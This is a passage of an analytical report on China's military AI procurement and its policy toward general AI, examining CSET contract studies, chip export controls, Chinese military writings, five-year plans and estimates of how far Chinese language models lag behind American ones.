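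Some of the study's other conclusions also go further than its contract counts support. Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that a plurality of the PLA's equipment contracts concerned information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, but by their own count these contracts came fourth, far behind those for vehicles. They also predicted that China would use AI to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare, but only five contracts were for autonomous underwater vehicles, and the prediction relies heavily on research papers, demonstrations and company advertisements.

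Fedasiuk and colleagues relied on advertisements most when discussing command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their forces. They had only 15 contracts to study, so they described products from companies that claimed the Chinese military as a client. One company, StarSee, advertised software that identifies foreign weapons and calculates how much of a threat they pose. The researchers said they could not confirm that the Chinese military had bought each system, and they thought the most important projects of this kind were probably secret.

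### The suppliers

Of the 343 contracts, 331 named a supplier, for a total of 273 different suppliers. The researchers looked up each one on its own website, on job sites and in Chinese ownership records. They classified 166 of them, or 61 percent, as private companies, most with fewer than 50 employees. No supplier won more than four contracts.

Most of the 273 suppliers were private, and most of the private ones were founded after 2010. But only 108 suppliers, or 40 percent, were both, so the executive summary is wrong to say that most suppliers were private companies founded after 2010.

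Just 22 suppliers, or 8 percent, were on the American government's lists of companies that face export or investment restrictions. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, a distributor of American and Japanese measuring instruments, was not on them. It won a contract to supply sensors to a state-owned missile and satellite maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The American venture firm Sequoia Capital had invested in two of the suppliers. For officials who wanted tighter controls, such cases were probably more useful than any estimate of Chinese spending, because they involved things the United States could change.

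### The $1.6 billion estimate

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They began with China's official defense budget for 2021, $209 billion. Equipment accounted for 41 percent of the budget in 2017, the last year with detailed figures, so they assumed the same share for 2021, or about $86 billion. They then multiplied this by 1.9 percent, the AI share of public contracts.

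This calculation treats AI's share of contracts as its share of spending, although a contract for bullet packaging counts the same as one for a warship. The 205 AI contracts with a listed price averaged $240,000. If other contracts cost more on average, the method overstates AI spending.

It also assumes that AI takes the same share of secret purchases as of public ones. Under that assumption, it doesn't matter how much of the equipment budget is public. If the shares differ, it matters a great deal. Suppose that a fraction *p* of equipment money goes through public contracts and that AI takes a share *s* of the secret remainder. AI spending is then $86 billion × (0.019*p* + *s*(1 − *p*)), which gives these results in billions of dollars:

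| Public share of equipment money | No AI in secret purchases | AI takes 1.9% of them | AI takes 5% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

In the sample, 87 percent of the awards were public, but the public share of the money was probably much lower because the largest weapons programs are likely to be secret. The researchers called $1.6 billion a floor, arguing that the costliest AI projects are probably classified and that much of the money for a new technology goes to research. Their argument is reasonable, but the first column shows that $1.6 billion is not a true minimum.

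The prices in the notices support an estimate much lower than $1.6 billion a year. The 205 priced contracts totaled $49 million. (An endnote converts this to 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too much.) If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, the PLA and its companies spent about $82 million in eight months, or roughly $120 million a year. For the $1.6 billion estimate to be right, the public notices would have to capture only about 8 percent of AI spending. That could well be true, but nobody outside the Chinese government can check it.

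The study then compared Chinese and American military spending, using a range for China from its own figure of $1.6 billion to the $2.7 billion ceiling that Acharya and Arnold had put on Chinese military AI research in 2018. It concluded that Chinese spending was "likely on par with that of the U.S. military". The American estimates it cited were $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese contracts include drones, so the comparable American total is $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which is above most of the Chinese range. However, the $1.6 billion is for purchases and the $2.7 billion is for research, so it may make more sense to add them, for a total of up to $4.3 billion. Lower prices in China would narrow any gap further. The two militaries may spend roughly the same amount, but these figures are too weak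 to establish that.

### American chips in military orders

In 2022 CSET searched the same notices for AI chips. Its paper *Silicon Twist* reports 24 public contracts for 97 chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them. CSET found no public order for a high-end AI chip from a Chinese designer such as Huawei.

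The buyers went through seven intermediary vendors, none of which appeared on American lists of restricted customers. CSET thought that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export license under the rules of the time, so the study exposed a gap in the law more than it exposed smuggling. The quantity was also tiny, since four chips per contract would equip a laboratory but not train a large model. The study is good evidence that the PLA preferred American designs and could get them, but weak evidence about how much computing power it had.

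As with the chokepoint articles, officials could take this finding as reassurance or as a reason to cut off the supply. CSET argued that pursuing individual vendors was like playing "whack-a-mole" and that a complete embargo would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. It proposed that the United States and its allies control chips by their technical characteristics instead of by buyer, though it conceded that whether Washington should even try to manage the PLA's access was "a contentious issue". The October 2022 chip controls closely resembled this proposal, but that doesn't prove the study persuaded anyone. They set limits by performance and stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 to China.

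### Award notices from 2023 and 2024

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied a larger sample of contract awards in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collecting 2,857 AI-related notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices by keyword search, used large language models to sort them and extract names and prices, and checked some of the results by hand. Their definition of AI was also broad, including virtual reality and smart manufacturing.

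The 2,857 notices found over two years can't be compared with the 343 found in eight months of 2020, because the two studies applied different filters to different collections of notices. Within the newer sample, the number of notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, though the study reports 16 percent. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent. McFaul and colleagues warned that they were missing contracts from early 2023 and could not draw definitive conclusions, yet they wrote that the PLA had "significantly expanded" its AI purchases. Some of the rise may come from buyers and sellers using the AI label more freely after chatbots made it fashionable.

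The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, close to the average in 2020. If the rest have the same average price, the total is about $730 million over two years, or around $370 million a year, out of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars. Like the earlier notices, these record much less than $1.6 billion a year.

The contracts drew bids from 3,789 organizations, of which 1,560 won at least one. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations, then focused on the 338 organizations that had won at least two. Of these, 243 were companies that declare no state ownership, which the researchers called nontraditional vendors. The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises in the table below is calculated from their average contract value.

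| Repeat winners | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. State-owned enterprises received 63 percent of the spending. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defense industry. Counting contracts therefore makes China's private technology sector look more important to the PLA, relative to the old defense industry, than counting money does.

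The category also depends on what companies choose to disclose. iFlytek Digital was the leading nontraditional vendor, with 20 contracts. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which has been under American export restrictions since 2019, reportedly sold its stake in the firm in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues wrote that many vendors in this group almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They did not classify the organizations that won only one contract, which may include many more small private firms. Because *Harnessed Lightning* used ownership records and included one-time winners, its 61 percent figure and the newer 72 percent figure don't show a trend.

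McFaul and colleagues thought it unclear whether military-civil fusion explained what they found. They noted that few of the newer suppliers face American sanctions, and recommended building an evidence-based system that blocks the PLA from acquiring advanced technology while allowing harmless research with Chinese partners to continue.

### What the PLA asks for

A contract award records a deal, while a request for proposals tells companies what the buyer wants them to build, usually in more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, focusing on systems for gathering information, directing forces and choosing targets. *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List*, a review by the security company Rescana, puts the number of requests at over 9,000. CSET's online summary of the study lists requests for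 software to merge data from many sensors and for tools to help commanders make decisions, some by using public information for strategic choices and others by helping with targeting. *Harnessed Lightning* had found little buying in this area and suggested that secrecy probably hid most of it. The requests suggest that the PLA was indeed interested in such systems.

The same three researchers drew broader conclusions in CSET's *China's AI Arsenal*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they found requests for drone swarms and deepfakes, and work on small robots that would disable enemy satellites. Many requests had short deadlines, which allow quick and fairly cheap tests. They also wrote that the PLA was held back by its limited combat experience and a lack of data such as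 the radar signatures of foreign weapons. They feared that it might use AI to make up for inexperienced officers and so misread a crisis. They thought the competition depended on which side could develop and scale new capabilities faster, but also called for diplomatic channels on the responsible use of military AI.

Much of this is evidence of intent, because a request may attract no suitable bid and a delivered system may not work. The difference between what the military requests and what it receives is especially large for chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reported on a study by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese business. WireScreen found 540 requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025. Almost half were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, both under American export controls, but the records do not show whether controlled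 chips reached the military. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages of suppliers, which suggests that the controls made buying harder without stopping it.

In April 2026 two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, used this evidence in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which they wrote just before a House committee was due to discuss bills on chip exports. They cited a PLA laboratory's request in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, and another unit's request in 2024 for supercomputer time with access to Nvidia chips. Other requests called for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including one for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The PLA can therefore benefit from American chips without owning any, by using models that Chinese companies train on them.

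These documents show PLA units requesting American chips, despite the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. But McFaul and Bresnick accepted that the records could not show how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the requests required domestic technology. They still concluded that "inaction risks far graver consequences" than the cost of tighter controls to industry. In 2022 CSET had used similar evidence and stressed that there were too many unknowns for a confident answer. The newer records are more numerous and more detailed, but the scale of the PLA's use is still unknown. Much of the added urgency therefore comes from the researchers' judgment of the stakes.

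### China closes its databases

In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that China had restricted foreign access to data partly because American think-tank reports had alarmed senior officials. According to Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*, the Journal cited people with knowledge of the matter and named two Washington think tanks, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The reports used public Chinese sources to study sensitive topics such as cooperation between the military and private organizations. *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) listed the PLA's purchases of semiconductors among these topics, which fits the subject of *Silicon Twist*.

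The restrictions covered company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks, according to investingLive's summary of the Journal's reporting. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing* confirms that CSET learned in March 2023 that its access to CNKI, the Chinese database it had used to count scientific papers, had changed. CSET called the disruption "dismaying" and said it would continue its work.

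How much the think tanks contributed to the restrictions is uncertain. The Journal relied on anonymous sources and also described a wider campaign against foreign influence, and China had recently expanded its anti-espionage law. Schneider and Zhang wrote that the research "helped accelerate" the restrictions, which is easier to defend than saying it caused them. CSET researchers defended their work in Time as accurate and responsible, but its accuracy may have been part of the reason for the restrictions, since a true report about military chip suppliers threatens Beijing more than a false one.

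The closure was not complete, and CSET's later studies rely on notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CSET's sample is missing contracts from January to April 2023, when access was tightening, though the gap may have another cause. The later records are also harder to interpret, because Chinese officials now know that American researchers read them and may keep the most revealing ones offline. If published requests for Nvidia chips fall, the PLA could be making fewer requests or hiding more of them.

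CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), by its head of research, argues that the restrictions make both countries less safe because rivals who know less about each other are more likely to miscalculate. CNAS had an interest in the argument, but it is sound. Most of the public contracts were small and ordinary, and analysts who can't see them have to rely more on speeches, plans and military journals, whose authors describe what they hope AI will do.

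## What Chinese texts say about AI warfare and general AI

Chinese plans, speeches and military journals are the main public evidence of what China's leaders and officers want from AI, but they vary greatly in authority. A five-year plan commits the whole government, at least on paper, while an article in a military journal may express only its author's opinion. Readers in Washington can easily confuse the two when a translated sentence is quoted without its source.

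### How much authority a text carries

The most authoritative texts come from the top of the party and the state, including Xi Jinping's reports to party congresses, the five-year plans, the State Council's formal opinions and, on military matters, the defense white papers. Statements by senior officers carry less weight. For example, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake China's competitors. Articles by officers, defense engineers and academics carry the least weight, although there are far more of them.

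*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) points out that the PLA has never published official guidance on how it would fight with AI, and that it keeps its definitions vague on purpose. But Chinese strategists and defense academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles on the subject. American descriptions of "Chinese doctrine" on AI warfare are therefore probably descriptions of a selection of these writings.

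In these essays, complaints about equipment are more credible than boasts about AI, though neither shows what the PLA will do. An engineer who promises that AI will transform war may want funding for his laboratory. An officer who tells colleagues in a Chinese-language journal that their equipment doesn't work takes a professional risk, and his readers are well placed to notice if he is wrong.

Official statements are also imperfect predictors of what the Chinese military does. He Lei, a lieutenant general and former deputy director of the Academy of Military Sciences, called on the United Nations to restrict AI in warfare. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* contrasts his appeal with the Chinese military's use of Llama, a language model from the American company Meta, and concludes that Beijing has no real interest in reducing the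 risks. That conclusion is too strong, because a government can want limits on a weapon and keep developing it until rivals accept them. But anyone who relied on He's speech alone would have misjudged what the Chinese military was doing.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gives the forces modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization uses information technology to improve command, guide precise strikes and exploit space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization adds AI and other advanced technologies, and the PLA expects intelligentized warfare to come next.

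In 2017 Xi told the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for the PLA to develop all three together. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, gives priority to the transition to intelligentized warfare, according to Janes, a defense publisher. The PLA's interest in AI is therefore official policy, whether or not any particular essay is authoritative.

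The authors whom Bresnick read describe roughly the following sequence. Sensors on satellites, drones and ships collect information, and fast networks carry it to software that merges it into a single picture of the battlefield. AI then helps commanders choose targets, plan strikes and assess the damage. Each side tries to complete this cycle faster than its opponent. Some authors also expect swarms of drones, psychological operations and far fewer people on the battlefield. The authors agree that the connections between the parts matter more than the parts themselves. RAND studies have likewise found that Chinese experts expect the side with the better system of systems to win.

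This vision is ambitious, but much of it resembles what American officers want. The PLA hasn't defined "intelligentized" precisely. The term can refer to an autonomous weapon or to software for scheduling repairs, so a plan for more intelligentization gives little indication of which one China will buy.

### The obstacles Chinese authors describe

Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, asked what Chinese experts thought of their own country's progress. He began with a partial copy, made on 30 March 2023, of the Chinese journal database CNKI. He selected articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He then read the titles and abstracts, kept the 130 articles relevant to military AI and read those in full.

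Of the 130 articles, 59 discussed barriers to developing or using military AI, and he analyzed these closely. Twenty came from authors affiliated with the PLA, 16 from the defense industry and 12 from academics at civilian universities. The other 11 came from a ministry, companies without clear military links or authors with no listed affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies.

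| Obstacle | What the authors report | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Some units keep records on paper; exercises are milder than combat, and China has not fought a war in over four decades | Simulated data, methods that learn from few examples, help from commercial firms |
| Trust | Users can't see why a system recommends an action, and an enemy can deceive it | Thorough testing; at least one author urges caution in using military AI at all |
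| Networks | Links struggle with live video, jamming disrupts them, and they barely work underwater | 5G, networks that reorganize themselves, vehicles that need less contact with operators |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors trail the best foreign ones | State funding, or large numbers of weaker sensors |
| Standards | Developers work in "scattered and chaotic conditions", so their systems may not work together | Common standards for data, algorithms and equipment |
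| Testing | Nobody can test a weapon in every situation it may meet, and trials are expensive | Simulations, shared test data and dedicated sites |

Most authors thought that the United States was ahead in military AI. Writers from a Tsinghua University laboratory said that China's military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought might be an exaggeration. Many authors also feared that unreliable systems could start or escalate a war, or kill civilians and friendly troops. Bresnick contrasted these misgivings with some American accounts of Chinese views, such as the NSCAI's final report. But the Chinese authors generally wanted China to build the systems.

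The study shows that these worries exist but not how common they are, since Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed barriers. The other 71 of the 130 articles (55 percent) did not. His search terms also affected his finding that most of the writers he cites thought new technology could damage strategic stability, because a search for "strategic stability" will find people who study threats to it.

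His analysis may also exaggerate China's weaknesses in two ways. Because open criticism of the PLA can harm a career, he treated an author's recommendation as evidence of a current shortcoming, but people also recommend improvements to things that already work. And many of the problems, such as the difficulty of explaining a neural network's decisions, affect every military. Bresnick thought China's difficulties might be distinctive in data, sensors, standards and testing. Censorship probably makes the sample understate China's weaknesses by removing the harshest criticism.

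The writers he studied may not know about the PLA's newest systems, and those who do know could not write about them, so he did not claim that these writers influence the armed forces. Nearly all the articles also predate the American chip controls of October 2022.

CSET's procurement studies, by contrast, emphasize how much AI the PLA is trying to buy. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because an army that lacks good data has good reason to buy software for handling it. The 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article on PLA requests again mentioned the lack of combat experience and data, which is some sign that these obstacles have lasted.

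The studies encourage different responses, though. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Bresnick called China's military AI a pressing concern but urged Americans to "right-size the threat". His *Roadblocks* study recommended talks with China on limiting AI in nuclear command and on standards for testing military systems. These proposals fit the concern about arms races that Open Philanthropy expressed when explaining its first grant to CSET. The study offers less support for a simple verdict on who is winning than a count of contracts would.

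### The case that China is seeking general AI by other routes

CSET has also published the most developed argument that China is seeking general AI. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, may never match people across most intellectual tasks because they invent facts and reason poorly. American and European companies have invested heavily in them anyway. China develops LLMs too, but its government supports other approaches as well. If LLMs stall, they conclude, China could reach general AI first, much as patient state support helped it dominate the solar panel industry.

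The main alternatives to LLMs are embodied AI, in which a robot or simulated agent learns by acting in an environment, and brain-inspired AI, which copies features of real neurons that ordinary neural networks leave out. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares the achievements of China's LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. He wants AI that pursues built-in values instead of following patterns in data. Hannas and colleagues think this appeals to the Communist Party, which worries about chatbots it can't reliably censor. If so, Beijing has a motive for funding alternatives that is unrelated to beating the United States.

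The researchers' evidence comes from scientists' statements, government documents and research papers. Beijing's city government called in 2023 for "new paths" to general AI. In 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China should explore multiple ways to develop general AI. The researchers also found 78 papers through searches that combined terms for general AI and LLMs. They reviewed 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on the weaknesses of LLMs.

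These sources show that prominent, state-funded scientists doubt LLMs and are working on alternatives, but not how much money or effort goes into the alternatives. The 24 papers were chosen to illustrate the argument, and several, judging by their titles, are about improving LLMs. Of the five items in the part of Beijing's plan that Hannas and colleagues discuss, four concern LLMs and one concerns new paths. Zhu also has a professional stake in the claim that LLMs are a dead end, because he founded his institute on that premise. Many Western scientists say the same, and nobody takes their doubts as evidence of an American strategy.

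The technical premise has also held up poorly. The 2025 study noted that the best AI systems solved about 30 percent of the puzzles in the ARC test, while people solved 80 percent on average. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5 percent for that model on the original version of the test. LLMs may still fall short of general AI, but betting on them looks less risky than it did in January 2025.

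A second study, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), describes Wuhan as a test bed for embodied AI. There the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a group led by Peking University are introducing AI into local businesses and deploying a "social simulator" meant to extend AI to all aspects of daily life. Hannas, Chang and Chou acknowledge that large models still account for a significant part of Chinese investment in AI. In January they had avoided the term "AGI" because of its associations with emotion and consciousness, but in May they put it in their subtitle.

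Newsweek profiled the Wuhan study, and CSET's *China’s Next-Level AI Could Overtake US* repeats Hannas's conclusion that spending billions more on data centers will not be enough. He wanted the United States to fund a wider range of AI research. That recommendation makes sense even if China isn't racing, since relying on a single method is risky.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson (2025) argues more broadly that the party sees pursuing AGI and spreading AI through the economy as parts of one project. He lists local programs that use the Chinese term for general AI, including Beijing's measures, competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, and a Shanghai notice of April 2025 that divides the field into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

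The local programs show that Chinese officials are not ignoring AGI, but Johnson's interpretation of national policy is less well supported. He argues that a 2018 speech by Xi assumed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used", and he treats an industry ministry's instructions on general-purpose large models as a policy on AGI. By that standard, almost any support for advanced AI would confirm his view. He also cites a remark by Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty, as evidence of what the party-state believes.

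### The case that policy aims at economic use

Other specialists interpret many of the same documents as industrial policy. RAND contrasts Washington's talk of a race to AGI with a more practical discussion in Beijing. The Chinese government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion in value to other industries. Kyle Chan of Brookings testified to a House committee in April 2026 that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines.

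Chan attributed this focus partly to a shortage of computing power and capital, so it is less reassuring than it first appears. If China obtained enough chips, its priorities could change even if its leaders' goals did not. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, likewise find that Chinese policy has shifted between promoting AI and controlling it as leaders' views of the economy and of China's technological position have changed. Plans written while chips are scarce may therefore be a poor guide to later policy.

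*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, sets out assumptions behind the strongest version of the idea of an AI race, including that AI can speed up AI research itself and that the leader can eventually keep its advantage forever (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Chinese leaders could want general AI as a useful technology without believing either. Hannas and Johnson's evidence is mostly about wanting the technology, while the American fear is mostly about the belief in permanent advantage.

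### The AI+ Initiative and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is the government's program for spreading AI through the economy. It covers science, industry, consumer services and public administration, sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and promotes open-source AI. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan ranks it as less important than the 2017 national AI plan and the 2023 rules on generative AI, but more important than most other Chinese AI policies. He says it may disappoint because local governments are short of cash and private investment has slumped.

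AI+ makes no direct reference to AGI, according to Chan's newsletter, High Capacity. Johnson still considers it part of Beijing's AGI strategy because it promotes AI agents and foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. But a company can use such models to run a factory without moving closer to human-level AI, so the text fits the economic reading better.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, gives some support to both sides. In it, the government promises to explore development paths for general AI. The translation "artificial general intelligence" comes from the state news agency, in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), and not from foreign analysts. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential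 national policy document to mention AGI, but that depends on the translation, because the 2017 plan had used the same Chinese term once, in a passage on mathematical models and theory.

The commitment is brief and tentative. A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, noted that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the writer Johanna Costigan noted that the government's annual work report, issued at the same meeting, didn't mention AGI at all. She concluded that officials consider AGI worth researching but not urgent. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, reached a similar view in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* and found that much of the plan's language on AI closely repeats AI+.

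Still, the plan is competitive in tone. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in the same forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan, and noted military metaphors about storming fortified positions. He found that it presents AI as a strategic contest, much as the American government's AI Action Plan does. The plan also favors some of the technologies that Hannas emphasizes. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expects planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces. Chinese leaders thus see a contest over AI in general, and the plan is consistent with a long-term interest in AGI, but it does not show that they are racing to get there first.

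### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Both sides can go on quoting the same half-sentence, so money, computing power and control over companies are better tests.

| Evidence | If China were racing to AGI | If economic use came first | Observed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National targets | A deadline or a dedicated budget for AGI | Targets for adoption and output | The clause on AGI has neither; AI+ has dated milestones |
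| Computing power | The state reserves the best chips for a few very large training runs | The state spreads capacity among many users | A network that pools computing power; a promise to explore "ultra-large" clusters |
| State funding | A sharp shift toward a few leading laboratories | Loans, subsidies and purchases across the economy | More bank lending to technology firms; government purchases of computing services |
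| Control of companies | Officials choose the research route and impose secrecy | Companies choose their own routes | More autonomy for leading companies; support for open-source models |
| Other routes to general AI | Large, growing budgets for them | Small research programs, or robots for industry | Embodied AI is a priority; nobody has published a reliable total |

Most of the entries in the last column come from specialists in the DigiChina forum. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained that the network is meant to send work to underused data centers. Chinese organizations use shared cloud services far less than American ones do, so scarce chips are spread across many small facilities. Moving those organizations to large cloud providers would save computing power, but it would mainly benefit ordinary users. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, emphasized that the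 plan lets leading companies choose their own technical routes, even on state-funded projects. A government running a crash program would be unlikely to allow that.

On balance, the evidence up to late 2026 favors the economic reading of national policy, though several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI on their own initiative. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. They also note that in 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. That recommendation was more explicit than anything in China's five-year plan, but it was not American policy. A Chinese analyst who treated it as policy would be making the same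 mistake as an American who treats a PLA officer's essay as doctrine.

The evidence is weakest on secret programs, which would leave few traces in published plans. Among public developments, the promised ultra-large computing clusters are the most likely to change this assessment. A cluster that rented capacity to thousands of firms would support the view that China is pursuing AI mainly for economic reasons, while one that the state reserved for a single laboratory's training runs would be the strongest sign so far of a race.

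## Estimates of China's lag in language models, 2023 to 2026

Whatever Beijing intends, American fears of losing an AI race depend heavily on how close Chinese models are to the best American ones. In April 2023 GovAI published the first detailed English-language study of China's large models, by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao. Two months later they and Helen Toner of CSET argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China was too far behind to justify leaving American AI unregulated. We can now check both works against three years of results.

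### The GovAI study of 26 models

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, examined 26 models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022. They chose the most significant ones by training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) and by parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They recorded each model's developers, funding, data, chips, test results and access rules. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and read Chinese online discussions.

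Most of the models worked mainly in Chinese, which made them hard to compare directly with American ones. Ding and Xiao therefore compared sizes first. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, while Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 had 245 billion. Ding and Xiao wrote that both Chinese models appeared within a year of GPT-3, though their own table shows that Yuan 1.0 came more than sixteen months later. They then looked at English-language tests and found that Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, which tests language understanding. They concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones.

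A model's parameter count is a poor measure of its quality, as Ding and Xiao partly recognized. PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3, but Huawei stopped training it after about 796 petaFLOP/s-days of computation, roughly a fifth of the 3,650 used for GPT-3. A petaFLOP/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Ding and Xiao also pointed out that WuDao 2.0, which the press had celebrated for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, was a family of separate models, and that no paper clearly described the version with 1.75 trillion parameters.

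The evidence that Chinese laboratories depended on American chips was stronger. Developers used Nvidia chips for 17 of the 26 models and only Chinese hardware for three, and did not identify a chipmaker for the other six. Huawei and other Chinese companies advertised their use of domestic technology, but few laboratories could do without Nvidia chips.

In January 2023 Ding and Xiao applied to use the four models or platforms then open to the public. Inspur and the developers of GLM-130B asked applicants to describe their backgrounds and intended uses, but Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did not. Ding and Xiao also found that 12 of the 26 papers or announcements discussed ethics or governance, mostly bias, misuse and environmental harm.

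That June, Ding told the magazine Asterisk that Chinese laboratories had taken about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3's results (Ding, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*).

### The case for regulating anyway

Also in June, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding 2023) answered an argument that technology executives were making in Washington. Sam Altman had warned the Senate in May that regulation could slow American companies and let China or someone else move faster. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said in 2021 that China was not busy stopping things through regulation.

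The three replied that Chinese models were well behind. Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, and users later found that the chatbot made mistakes in basic math and translation.

They also argued that China relied on foreign research, like a cyclist riding in the slipstream of faster riders, and would probably slow down if the leaders did. Chinese companies were also working under heavier restrictions than any Congress was considering. Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

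They concluded that the United States could regulate from a position of strength. They compared the fear of China to American officials' Cold War fear of bomber and missile gaps that turned out not to exist.

This argument depends heavily on the length of the lag. If regulation delayed every American model by six months, a lead of two or three years would survive whatever China did, but a lead of four months would survive only if Chinese laboratories also slowed down. The argument therefore relies more on the slipstream when the lag is shorter.

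The estimate of two or three years was also the weakest evidence in the essay. It came from conversations, and in April Ding and Xiao had described the best Chinese models as "not far behind". OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, after their sample ended, probably explains some of the change. CSET left the estimate out of its website summary of the essay, reporting only that Chinese AI lagged and relied on American technology.

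### How to calculate a lag in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

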